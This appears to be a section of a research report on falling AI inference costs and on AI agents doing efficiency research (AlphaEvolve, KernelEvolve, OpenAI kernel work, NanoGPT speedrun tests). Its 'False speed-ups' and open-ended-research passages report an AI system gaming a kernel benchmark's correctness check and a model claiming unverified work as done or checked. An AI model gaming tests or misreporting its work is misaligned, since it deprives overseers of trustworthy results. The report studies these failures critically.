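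### Estimates of the yearly fall

Epoch AI first estimated in March 2025 that the price per token of matching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest drops were the most recent, so Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

Newer studies with more data give lower figures. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score, including running a model at a lower effort setting. Since 2023, the price of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

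Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks, and fitted this equation to each:

log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

The coefficient c gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The analysis uses a scale on which going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. It also leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. This suits a buyer who always picks the best deal, but it makes the estimated decline faster. With every model included, the yearly fall in price is 3.8-fold instead of 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond, and 7-fold instead of 11.7-fold on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

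The evidence is most limited for the kind of work closest to AI research. Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points for SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs. They estimate that running costs fall 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a 47% rise.

Zhu's estimated rate of decline is far lower than the others. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single measure of capability and estimated that the list price per token at a fixed capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The whole fall came in 2025, and the estimated price did not drop between January and July 2026.

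Zhu's index tracks the typical model on sale, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest, but this explains little of the gap. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price still fell by just 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. A 13-fold fall would require either that each year's new models use about a sixth as many tokens as the previous year's to reach the same score, or that small models do much better on Epoch AI's five benchmarks than they do in general. The first would be a real saving, but the second would mean that the 13-fold figure overstates how fast the cost of broad ability is falling.

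Zhu could not determine which it was. The only available counts of tokens per task came from one measurement in summer 2026 and covered 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had found to be cheapest at some score. For this reason, Zhu withdrew an earlier result on the price per task.

### Why the best models still cost more to run

While each level of ability gets cheaper, the best models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, although they had only five to seven record holders per benchmark. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, setting the new record costs ten times as much as setting the last one.

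The rising cost of setting records affects how expensive a first human-level AI is when it appears, while the price of a constant level of performance describes how its cost changes afterwards.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from spending more on inference. On GPQA Diamond, record scores rose 48% faster than scores at a fixed cost. The difference was only 12% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on AIME. If AI research resembles those two tests, the first system able to do it might be less expensive than the argument from inference scaling implies.

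### Hardware, software and competition

Prices can fall because chips improve, because models and code improve, or because sellers accept smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes using open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. Competition should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them. If their prices fall more slowly than prices overall, the difference is an estimate of the effect of shrinking profits. Dividing the rest of the price drop by the improvement in hardware leaves the part due to software.

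| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| From competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| From hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| From software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The two benchmarks give similar estimates for software, and almost all of the difference between their totals comes from competition. But the similarity is partly luck, because the 90% intervals for software run from about 1.5-fold to 7- or 8-fold. When the study includes open models that were no improvement on earlier ones, the software effect on GPQA Diamond disappears. "Software" here includes better training data and distillation as well as more efficient code.

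The hardware figure comes from an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of raw computing falls by 30% a year. Raw computing power is a poor guide to inference performance, which often depends more on memory. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, presents an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. In November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined that index with chip sales data. Capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

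Much of the growth in both figures came from buying more chips, so neither measures a fall in cost. But dividing one by the other shows that a unit of raw computing came with about 1.8 times as much inference capacity as a year earlier. A hardware adjustment based on raw computing leaves out this gain. If this gain had applied throughout the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, hardware would account for a 2.5-fold yearly fall in the price of open models and software for only a 1.8-fold fall.

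That is probably too low for software. Li's figures cover a later period, and the gain may have been smaller before newer systems with fast links between chips became common. A chip's speed also depends on the code written for it, so part of the 1.8-fold gain may come from software. Even so, a threefold yearly gain from software seems to be in the upper part of the plausible range rather than the middle.

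### How long the gap would take to close

If costs fall at a steady rate, the time needed for an AI to match the human price is:

years = log(starting cost ratio) ÷ log(yearly fall)

| Yearly fall | What the rate describes | From a ratio of 10 | From a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Zhu's price per token | 4.5 years | 9 years |
| 3-fold | Software alone (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
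| 4.6-fold | Software and hardware (open models) | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 10-fold | Top of the range in Gundlach and colleagues | 1 year | 2 years |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI's average | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

The bottom rows describe what customers pay, which competition lowers without making the system any cheaper to run, so they need adjustment before they apply to a developer running the system for its own research. The threefold row is the closest match for a developer that keeps its present chips. If it also replaces its chips as better ones come out, the 4.6-fold row fits better. All the times cover only the cost of running the system. If people have to check its work, the cost of that checking does not fall with the price of tokens.

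The starting ratio matters more when costs fall slowly. A ratio of 20 instead of 10 lengthens the wait by about eight months if costs fall threefold a year, but by only about three months if they fall 13-fold a year.

The faster running costs fall without human-level AI, the less time the AI researchers can save. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a cost ratio of 10 would reach 1 in under 11 months without them, so they could save at most 11 months. At threefold a year, they could save up to about two years. Greenblatt's 20-fold starting rate, taken from the step between GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, is faster than any rate in the table, so it leaves them less time to save than most of these studies would.

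All of these baselines include some help from AI. By mid-2026, when Epoch AI's data end, AI agents were already doing some of the developers' engineering. The recent trend therefore shows roughly how fast people working with 2026 AI can cut costs. That makes it a fair comparison for a human-level system, but it overstates what people could do alone.

### What could make the baseline misleading

Small models can learn to match an older model on a benchmark without matching it in other ways. GPQA Diamond has a fixed set of questions, and developers can train on similar ones or even on the questions themselves. GPT-5.6 Luna's score therefore doesn't show that it could replace o3-mini on every task for a 725th of the price. Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

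Zhu checked for signs of this problem in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. The test could examine nine of them, and six behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if answers had leaked into training data. Removing those six left the ranking of the models almost unchanged but considerably lowered the estimated price fall, from 53% a year to 30% by one method. The benchmarks could still be used to rank models, but they were much less reliable for measuring the gaps in quality between them, and estimates of price at a fixed quality depend on those gaps.

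Past cost declines depended partly on distillation from stronger models, but the first human-level AI will have no stronger model to learn from. Its developer could distill the system's own high-inference answers instead, though Ord doubted that this would go smoothly. Otherwise the developer would have to wait for the next generation of models. The historical rate therefore depended partly on companies paying to train better models, and a developer that put all its effort into making one system cheaper might not match it.

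Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to running costs. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that different companies' prices for the same model often differed by up to a factor of ten, and estimated that many proprietary models sold at a substantial mark-up. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell suddenly for proprietary models with middling GPQA Diamond scores but not for open models, which suggests that competition had cut profits.

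A shortage of chips can have the opposite effect. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. A developer could then halve its running costs without cutting its prices. This might help explain why Zhu's index stopped falling in 2026, although Zhu's data are not enough to test this explanation.

The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye report an initial decline of 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, which slows to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those points, a cost ratio of 10 would fall to 1 in about seven months and a ratio of 100 in about 16. Using the average rate would overstate the wait at first, while extrapolating from the first few months would greatly understate it. A developer whose costs dropped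 fourfold in the two quarters after it put its first AI researchers to work could easily credit them with savings that usually come at that stage.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. Any part of the early drop that comes from this would not help a developer running its own system, because it never paid the premium. But Gundlach and colleagues found that among open models, which should carry little premium, prices also fell faster at high scores than at low ones. So at least part of the early drop is probably a real reduction in cost.

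## Savings from AI-written improvements in working systems

Google, Meta and OpenAI have used AI to make their own computing cheaper and have published some of the results. The gains range from 0.7% to 17-fold, but the largest are for single parts of much bigger systems. How much a result matters for the cost of running AI depends on the improved part's share of that cost, who chose the problem, who checked the answer, and whether the method would work again.

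### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeated trial and selection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that an engineer first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores each version. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It takes some earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
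2. A language model proposes changes to the code. Google used a fast model for most suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
3. The test runs the new version and scores it. Easy tests come first, so bad versions rarely reach the expensive ones.
4. The promising versions go into the database, which keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one approach.

A bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to test it. But the method works only on problems where a program can score the answer, which rules out much of a researcher's job.

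The search itself is cheap for a company of Google's size. It needs thousands of suggestions, and Novikov and colleagues considered it feasible to use around 100 hours of computing to test each one. At $2 an hour, 5,000 tests of that length would cost $1 million, and timing a kernel takes far less than 100 hours.

### From a faster part to a smaller bill

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of its Gemini models. The kernel splits each large matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix and the chip. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule for choosing the size. Google ran AlphaEvolve on half of the matrix shapes its engineers used and kept the other half to check that the new rule worked more generally. On average, the new rule made the kernel 23% faster than the rule Google's experts had written, but it cut Gemini's training time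 by only 1%.

The gap between those two figures follows from a simple rule:

share of total time saved = share of time the part takes × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 19% less time. If that shortens training by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5% of training time. Even eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%.

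| Share of time the part takes | Saving if it runs 1.23 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 17 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 9% | 25% | 47% |

Making a part that takes half of the total time run twice as fast saves about five times as much time as making a part that takes a twentieth of the total run 17 times as fast.

Cutting a job's running time lowers the total bill in proportion to the job's share of it. If training runs that use the kernel make up half of a developer's computing, a 1% cut in training time lowers the bill by 0.5%. That would save $200 million on a bill of $40 billion a year, which is roughly what Anthropic now spends. This is a good return on a search that costs at most $1 million, but it hardly changes the price of an AI worker. A developer would need about 230 separate savings of 1% to make a system ten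 times cheaper.

### Google's other results

Google measured AlphaEvolve's best-known saving across all its data centers, so it needs no conversion to a company-wide figure. When a machine runs out of memory before its processors are fully used, the remaining processor capacity is wasted. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing which machine should run each job. Google tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then put it into service and confirmed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

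Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the formula as "continuously" recovering this capacity, meaning that the 0.7% saving lasts, not that Google gains another 0.7% each year. This saving is about half the 1.5% that fifty AI researchers at ten times the human price would need to break even in the earlier example. The formula balances memory against ordinary processors, so much of the recovered capacity may be of little use for running language models.

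AlphaEvolve also sped up attention, the step where a model relates each token to earlier ones, in a model that Google runs at large scale. It made the attention kernel up to 32.5% faster and the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and outputs 15% faster. Google's experts confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. Novikov and colleagues do not say how much of the model's running time was spent on attention. If it was a fifth, the faster kernel would have cut the total by about 5%.

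AlphaEvolve's change to a circuit for Google's TPU chips probably saved nothing by itself. It removed unnecessary bits from the circuit, which is used in matrix multiplication, and Google's designers approved it. But the automatic tools Google uses later in the design process found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip might have been identical without AlphaEvolve.

The system also saved engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues write that optimizing the Gemini kernel took days instead of "several months of dedicated engineering effort", though Google DeepMind put the earlier time at weeks in its announcement.

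A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days it had found better rules for which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and engineers used its ideas to shrink the storage space software needs by nearly 9%. None of these results includes a figure for the cost of running AI models.

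Some outside companies gained much more. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, made some of its models run about four times as fast. Google's experts had probably optimized the Gemini kernel more thoroughly than these companies had optimized their code. The developer of the first human-level AI will presumably have well-optimized code too, so Google's results are a better guide to how much that developer could save.

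### Meta's KernelEvolve

Meta uses more than 1,500 models to choose which ads people see. The models run on Nvidia and AMD chips, Meta's own MTIA chips and ordinary processors. Each type of chip needs its own versions of thousands of kernels, and an expert takes two to eight weeks to optimize one kernel for a new chip. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system Meta built to do this work in hours.

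KernelEvolve arranges its attempts as a tree, in which each version of a kernel branches off from an earlier one. The system picks promising versions and asks a language model, such as Claude 4.5 or GPT-5, to modify them. It can always continue from the fastest version, or use a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes explores weaker branches in case they lead to something better. Each version gets a score:

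score = running time of the PyTorch version ÷ running time of the new version

A version that crashes or gives wrong results scores zero. The system uses measurements from each run to guide the next attempt. For example, if slow memory is limiting a kernel's speed, the system looks up the chip's memory design and adds it to the prompt. This lookup is essential for MTIA, because outside companies' models were trained on no code for it.

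The resulting kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. The 17-fold gain was for one step of training on an MTIA chip. An attention kernel for Meta's Llama 3.1 language model became 4.6 times as fast. PyTorch is a general library that works on many kinds of chips, so it is easier to beat than code written by an expert for one chip. *KernelEvolve* calls its kernels "competitive" with those written by experts.

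Meta's engineering post *KernelEvolve* (2026) is a better guide to savings because it gives results for whole models. One ads model, Andromeda, handled over 60% more requests on the same Nvidia chips, even though its kernels were already highly optimized. At 60% more requests for the same money, each request costs 37.5% less. Another model trained over 25% faster on MTIA, Meta's own AI chip, cutting its training cost by 20%. If Andromeda accounts for 5% of Meta's spending on ads models, its gain lowers that spending by about 1.9%.

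Writing a missing kernel can also save money, even if it is no faster than the old code, because it can let Meta move a whole model to a cheaper chip. If a chip lacks a kernel for even one step of a model, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers or keep the model off the chip altogether. In one comparison, adding separate servers raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

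### OpenAI's serving costs

OpenAI's figures are the most relevant to the cost of an AI researcher because they are for serving large language models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) explains that the company's software used to divide the requests on each chip into a fixed number of pieces. Codex studied several weeks of customer traffic and wrote rules that divide the work to suit the requests, which made token generation over 20% faster.

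Three months later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) credited GPT-5.6 Sol with larger savings. The model rewrote the kernels OpenAI uses to serve customers, and this and its other kernel work cut the total cost of serving by 20%. It also ran hundreds of experiments on the small model that drafts tokens for it, supervised the training of the new version, and intervened when hardware failed. The better drafts made token generation over 15% more efficient.

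If these three gains multiply and apply to the whole cost of serving, they cut it by about 42%:

0.8 × (1 ÷ 1.15) × (1 ÷ 1.2) = 0.58

That would lower a cost ratio of 10 to about 6. This estimate is generous because the second and third gains affect only token generation, and the gains may overlap. But the 20% cut alone would save $4.4 billion a year if it applied to all of the roughly $22 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on inference in 2026.

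OpenAI does not estimate what its engineers would have saved without the model. A 42% cut divides the cost of serving by 1.7, and software progress would do about the same in six months at the threefold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. AI may therefore be doing work that people would otherwise have done, which would maintain the usual trend without speeding it up.

Savings are harder to estimate from other announcements. In September 2026 OpenAI priced its GPT-6 Sol and Luna models at no more than half the price of their predecessors, and said that improvements to inference and caching had made this possible (Franzen 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). But the price also depends on competition and on how much profit OpenAI wants to make.

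In October, OpenAI introduced a mode of GPT-6 Astra that generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard mode. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, quotes OpenAI's head of inference on Astra's ability to write "high-performance kernels" for Nvidia's chips. But faster replies can cost more to produce. GPT-5.5's fast mode, for example, is 1.5 times as fast and costs 2.5 times as much.

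### The reported halving of inference costs

The largest reported saving is not known to have come from AI. In 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the discussions, that OpenAI engineers had told colleagues they could more than halve the cost of inference. Palazzolo credited the engineers and did not say that a model found the improvement. She could not establish what they had done, but suggested that it might involve lower precision, reusing stored results, larger batches or sending easy questions to cheaper models.

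OpenAI used the techniques to serve people using ChatGPT without an account, and at one point needed only a couple of hundred Nvidia chips to do so. At $2 an hour, 200 chips cost $3.5 million a year, so halving the cost of this service to that level would save about $3.5 million a year. Halving OpenAI's whole inference bill would save $11 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* notes that these visitors can use only a few of ChatGPT's features, so the method may not work as well for the full product.

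OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6's work appeared in the same year, but it seems to describe something other than the reported discovery. The 20% saving from kernels is much smaller than a halving, and OpenAI does not mention the discovery in its post.

### Choosing the problem and checking the answer

In most of these cases, people chose the problem. At Google, an engineer writes the test used to score AlphaEvolve's solutions, and at Meta an engineer specifies the operation, the chip and the performance goal. This preparation can take much longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. Google DeepMind had said that most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. Both may be true if a first test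 takes hours to write but one that leads to a useful answer takes months. Comparing days of searching with months of engineering could therefore leave out a lot of human work.

OpenAI's agents have taken over some of the decisions about what to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol searched customer traffic for waste that engineers had overlooked, then tested ways to remove it. OpenAI's engineers had still decided that serving costs were worth reducing.

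Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a similar division of labor. People set the goal and Claude can often work out the method, but Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. When a software upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days. This saved money by reducing the time that chips stood idle, though Anthropic doesn't say how much. Anthropic's best-known figure, a 52-fold speed-up of code that trains a small model, comes from a fixed internal test and not from a system in use.

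Kernels are easier to check than most research, because a program can compare a new kernel's results with the old one's. Meta does this automatically, and OpenAI built a tool to find numerical errors in kernels that GPT-5.6 writes. Measuring speed is more error-prone. Databricks' *Achieving extreme efficiency through specialized GPU kernel generation* warns that a "miraculously fast" result is often a measurement bug, such as work left over from an earlier run. Databricks, which sells AI services, found that its system could progress only as fast as people and tests could check its drafts.

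For this reason, savings measured in a running service, such as Google's 0.7%, are better evidence than kernel timings, and they tend to be smaller. Baseten, which runs models for customers, reports in *Agentic kernels in production* that AI-written kernels shortened response times by 42% for one image model and 15% for another, but raised the token output of MiniMax M3 by only 5.5%. The companies made all these measurements themselves, and each had a reason to publish its successes.

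### Repeating the savings

The methods work more than once. KernelEvolve produced correct code for 160 standard operations on three kinds of chip. Google has sold access to AlphaEvolve to any cloud customer since July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). OpenAI found further savings three months after its first announcement. In November, it described using its models to improve both its own chip designs and AMD's.

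Ten successive cuts of 20% would make a system about nine times cheaper. But repeating the method won't necessarily save 20% each time, because each cut leaves less waste to remove.

*KernelEvolve* notes that a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes many existing optimizations obsolete, which creates new room for improvement. An AI that rewrites the kernels for each new chip does valuable work every time, but part of that work only restores efficiency that the developer had already achieved on the old chip. Adding up the savings from successive generations would count that part twice.

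Meta has made the search cheaper by using records of past searches to train smaller models that write kernels. It reports that better models need fewer tokens and attempts to find a good kernel. This is a small working version of the loop Greenblatt described, but it covers one narrow task, and Meta gives no figure for how much cheaper each round has become.

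## Controlled tests of AI agents on efficiency research

Companies seldom report how many attempts failed or what engineers would have achieved in the same time. In a controlled test, every agent starts from the same code under known limits, and the tester records failures too. The best tests also compare the agents with people. The tasks are much smaller than a developer's real work, so a good score is only partial evidence that an agent could cut the cost of running a large model.

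### Speeding up code

In KernelBench, a widely used test of GPU programming, a model receives a piece of PyTorch code and writes kernels that should produce the same output faster. Researchers have since built harder versions. *KernelGenBench* (2026) covers several hardware platforms, and *D2K-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can turn an expert's design into an efficient kernel. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of the new model, describes a private test for OpenAI's own hardware. Astra presumably had little public code for that hardware to copy, but OpenAI reports that it performed strongly.

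In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had made the code in the company's kernel task 431 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that a person would need one hour to make it 4 times as fast, eight hours for 200 times and 40 hours for 300 times. The model beat the 40-hour estimate, but the starting code must have been very slow if a person could speed it up 200-fold in a day. The last 32 of those 40 hours would make the code only 1.5 times as fast as it was after eight. A developer whose engineers have already optimized its kernels is closer to that later stage, where gains are smaller.

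A harder test is to compare agents with experts who have already improved the same programs. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) did this with 102 optimization tasks from the histories of 10 codebases, comparing each agent's speed-up with the expert's. The best agents succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) used 498 such tasks from nine widely used code libraries and also found that agents did much worse than experts. The agents often worked on the wrong part of the program or took shortcuts. Models have improved so much since 2025 that these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

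### Training a small model faster

Several tests use the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which METR measured agents' costs, because it has a long public record of human progress. In mid-2025, agents could not reliably repeat that progress. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents given one record could match the next. Leading models of the time, such as o3-mini, fell short even with a detailed explanation of the code changes.

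A year later, agents could find many of the improvements themselves. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by Prime Intellect in August 2026, reports 153 runs with 18 models on a version of the contest about optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Contestants try to reach a fixed quality in as few training steps as possible. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Each run had eight H200 chips and no internet access.

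| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |

The final results are not a fair ranking, because Prime Intellect extended only the most promising runs. Fable 5 ran for nearly nine days and GPT-5.5 for about one. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, so the small gaps in the table mean little. But Fable 5 also led when Prime Intellect gave every model the same time, number of experiments or number of tokens.

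Almost all the models had similar ideas, but the best ones ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, went back to rejected ideas after changing other parts of the method, and removed changes that had stopped helping. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad result. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. This is further evidence against the argument that AI researchers are useless when experiments are scarce, since a more careful agent learns more from each experiment.

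The developers' own training tests also suggest rapid progress. OpenAI gives an agent one H100 and scores it by the share of training time it removes. The best human solution scores 72%, making training 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI says that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the task does not show whether an agent can design and run training at the largest scale. On Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 made training 70 times as fast on average, while a person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

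By September, Anthropic had stopped running these tasks on new models because recent ones had passed the highest human marks on many of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 instead reports that METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a low-budget version of the speedrun. Mythos 5.1 did "markedly better" than Fable 5 and Opus 5, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained the models on similar tasks.

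### The apple-picking argument

METR has compared optimization to picking apples: agents quickly strip the low branches but can't reach the high ones, while people are slower but can climb. If that is right, agents should beat people when time is short and fall behind when there is more of it. METR found this pattern in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that it gave to both agents and human experts. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts with two hours per task, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

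If the argument is right, running more copies of a costly AI would not produce the improvements that are harder to find. Even if one copy could do as much in a week as one researcher, a thousand copies might do far less than a thousand researchers. Greenblatt's figure of 20,000 human-equivalents would then overstate how much research the developer could get done. Savings would come in jumps, as each new model found improvements that the last one couldn't.

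Supporters of the argument point to the speedrun. In October 2024 a human contestant introduced Muon, a new optimizer that cut training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2. Two of the later patches credited to AI saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. Matching Muon would take about 23 successive savings of 1%.

That comparison is too harsh on the agents, because Muon came early in the contest and most later human contributions were also small. According to METR, records 19 to 82 together cut training time by 57%, and none saved more than 8%. That averages about 1.3% per record, close to what the AI patches saved. METR (2026) also rated the originality of the ideas in the first 77 records. It rated all four AI-credited records as shallow or moderate, but noted that a random sample of recent human records would look much the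 same. One AI system also discovered that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months.

Shallow improvements can also produce a large combined gain. By METR's classification, shallow and moderate changes made training 21 times as fast, out of a total speed-up of 31 times, which leaves a factor of only 1.5 for deeper ideas, including Muon. However, many of the shallow changes applied methods that researchers elsewhere had worked hard to invent. Ideas copied directly from elsewhere sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0 and ideas invented in the contest by 1.6. METR later estimated that an invented change takes about eight times as much work per 1% gain as a copied one. A leading developer that has already adopted the best published methods has fewer easy gains left.

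The 2026 tests support the claim that agents rarely invent methods, but not the claim that the savings agents find must be small. Fable 5 cut the number of training steps by 17% using techniques similar to published ones. None of Prime Intellect's runs produced a fundamentally new method. In about 10,000 earlier experiments, Prime Intellect found that agents were good at combining methods and tuning settings but needed new human records to keep improving.

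METR saw similar behavior in its July tests. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the training code, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said it would be less useful for other models. But the maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data. GPT-5.5 found that improvement by measuring where each step lost time.

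Outside these tests, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they made training roughly 11% faster. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) said that Karpathy had largely rediscovered AutoML, an older way of automating the search for good designs and settings. Unlike AutoML, an agent can also read papers and form hypotheses. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the company's automated system set records on two training benchmarks and one for GPU kernels. Such records show that agents can beat the best published results, but they don't show whether the agents used new ideas.

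How much the agents contribute still depends heavily on the test. In Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Prime Intellect's agents had a different task and up to three times as long, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the difference between them makes it risky to quote Fable 5's 82% as a general measure of how close AI is to human researchers.

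### Research without a score to improve

In the speedrun, an agent can always measure whether it is improving, but much research has no such score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues on the site Normal Tech, describes two case studies that tested agents on that kind of work. In each, the researchers behind an unpublished AI paper wrote down its main research question. An agent then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing to answer the question and write its own paper. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers.

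The original authors reviewed both of the agents' papers and rejected them. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. Their automatic reviews of their own drafts raised many of the problems the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results instead of running better experiments. They finished with hours left and more than half their budget for model use unspent.

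Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and a colleague, Arvind Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself, so they recruited collaborators with other views. The team still disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just got stuck on their first ideas. Better supporting software might fix some of the failures, such as the unspent budget, without a better model.

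METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 support the same conclusion. The model was below expert level at writing an open-ended research report and at judging conceptual arguments, despite doing so well on the speedrun. METR suspected that much AI research gives slower and more expensive feedback than these tests do, and so depends more on judgment.

Anthropic sampled 886 ordinary uses of Mythos 5 inside the company and found 41 cases of the model stating an unverified guess as fact and 16 of it reporting work as done or checked when it wasn't. If an AI doing efficiency research reports savings it never tested, people have to check all of its results, which adds to the cost of using it.

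### False speed-ups

Even a test with a clear score can give a false result. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said that its system, the AI CUDA Engineer, had written kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Outside programmers soon found that some of the kernels did not do the required work, and that one reported to be about 150 times as fast was actually three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the testing program handled memory, which let some kernels get past the check for correct answers. The system was searching for high scores, and exploiting the flaw scored higher than writing a good kernel.

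Testers now try to block such tricks. OpenAI's kernel test prohibits faking the benchmark or moving the work to the server's CPU. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a stricter version of KernelBench, which reduces the permitted numerical error from 0.01 to 0.0001, runs each kernel 32 times instead of once before timing begins, and then takes 128 timings instead of 10.

Some false gains come from luck, like the speedrun gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 that METR could not reproduce. Prime Intellect requires eight training runs per claimed record. Under its passing mark, a method that just misses the target has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, but an agent that submitted 650 such methods would have a 48% chance of getting at least one through.

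The testing equipment can cause errors too. Anthropic found that its training test had run on different types of processor, which affected the measured times. When it reran the tests on a single type of processor, Claude Sonnet 4.6's speed-up rose from 22-fold to 36-fold.

A weak baseline can make a real improvement look more valuable than it is. In AlgoTune, a test of numerical programs, an agent made one program 142 times as fast by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard fast library. Agents that started from kernels in SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, made those kernels 1.32 times as fast on average. The SGLang result is a better guide to what a developer could save on code it already uses.

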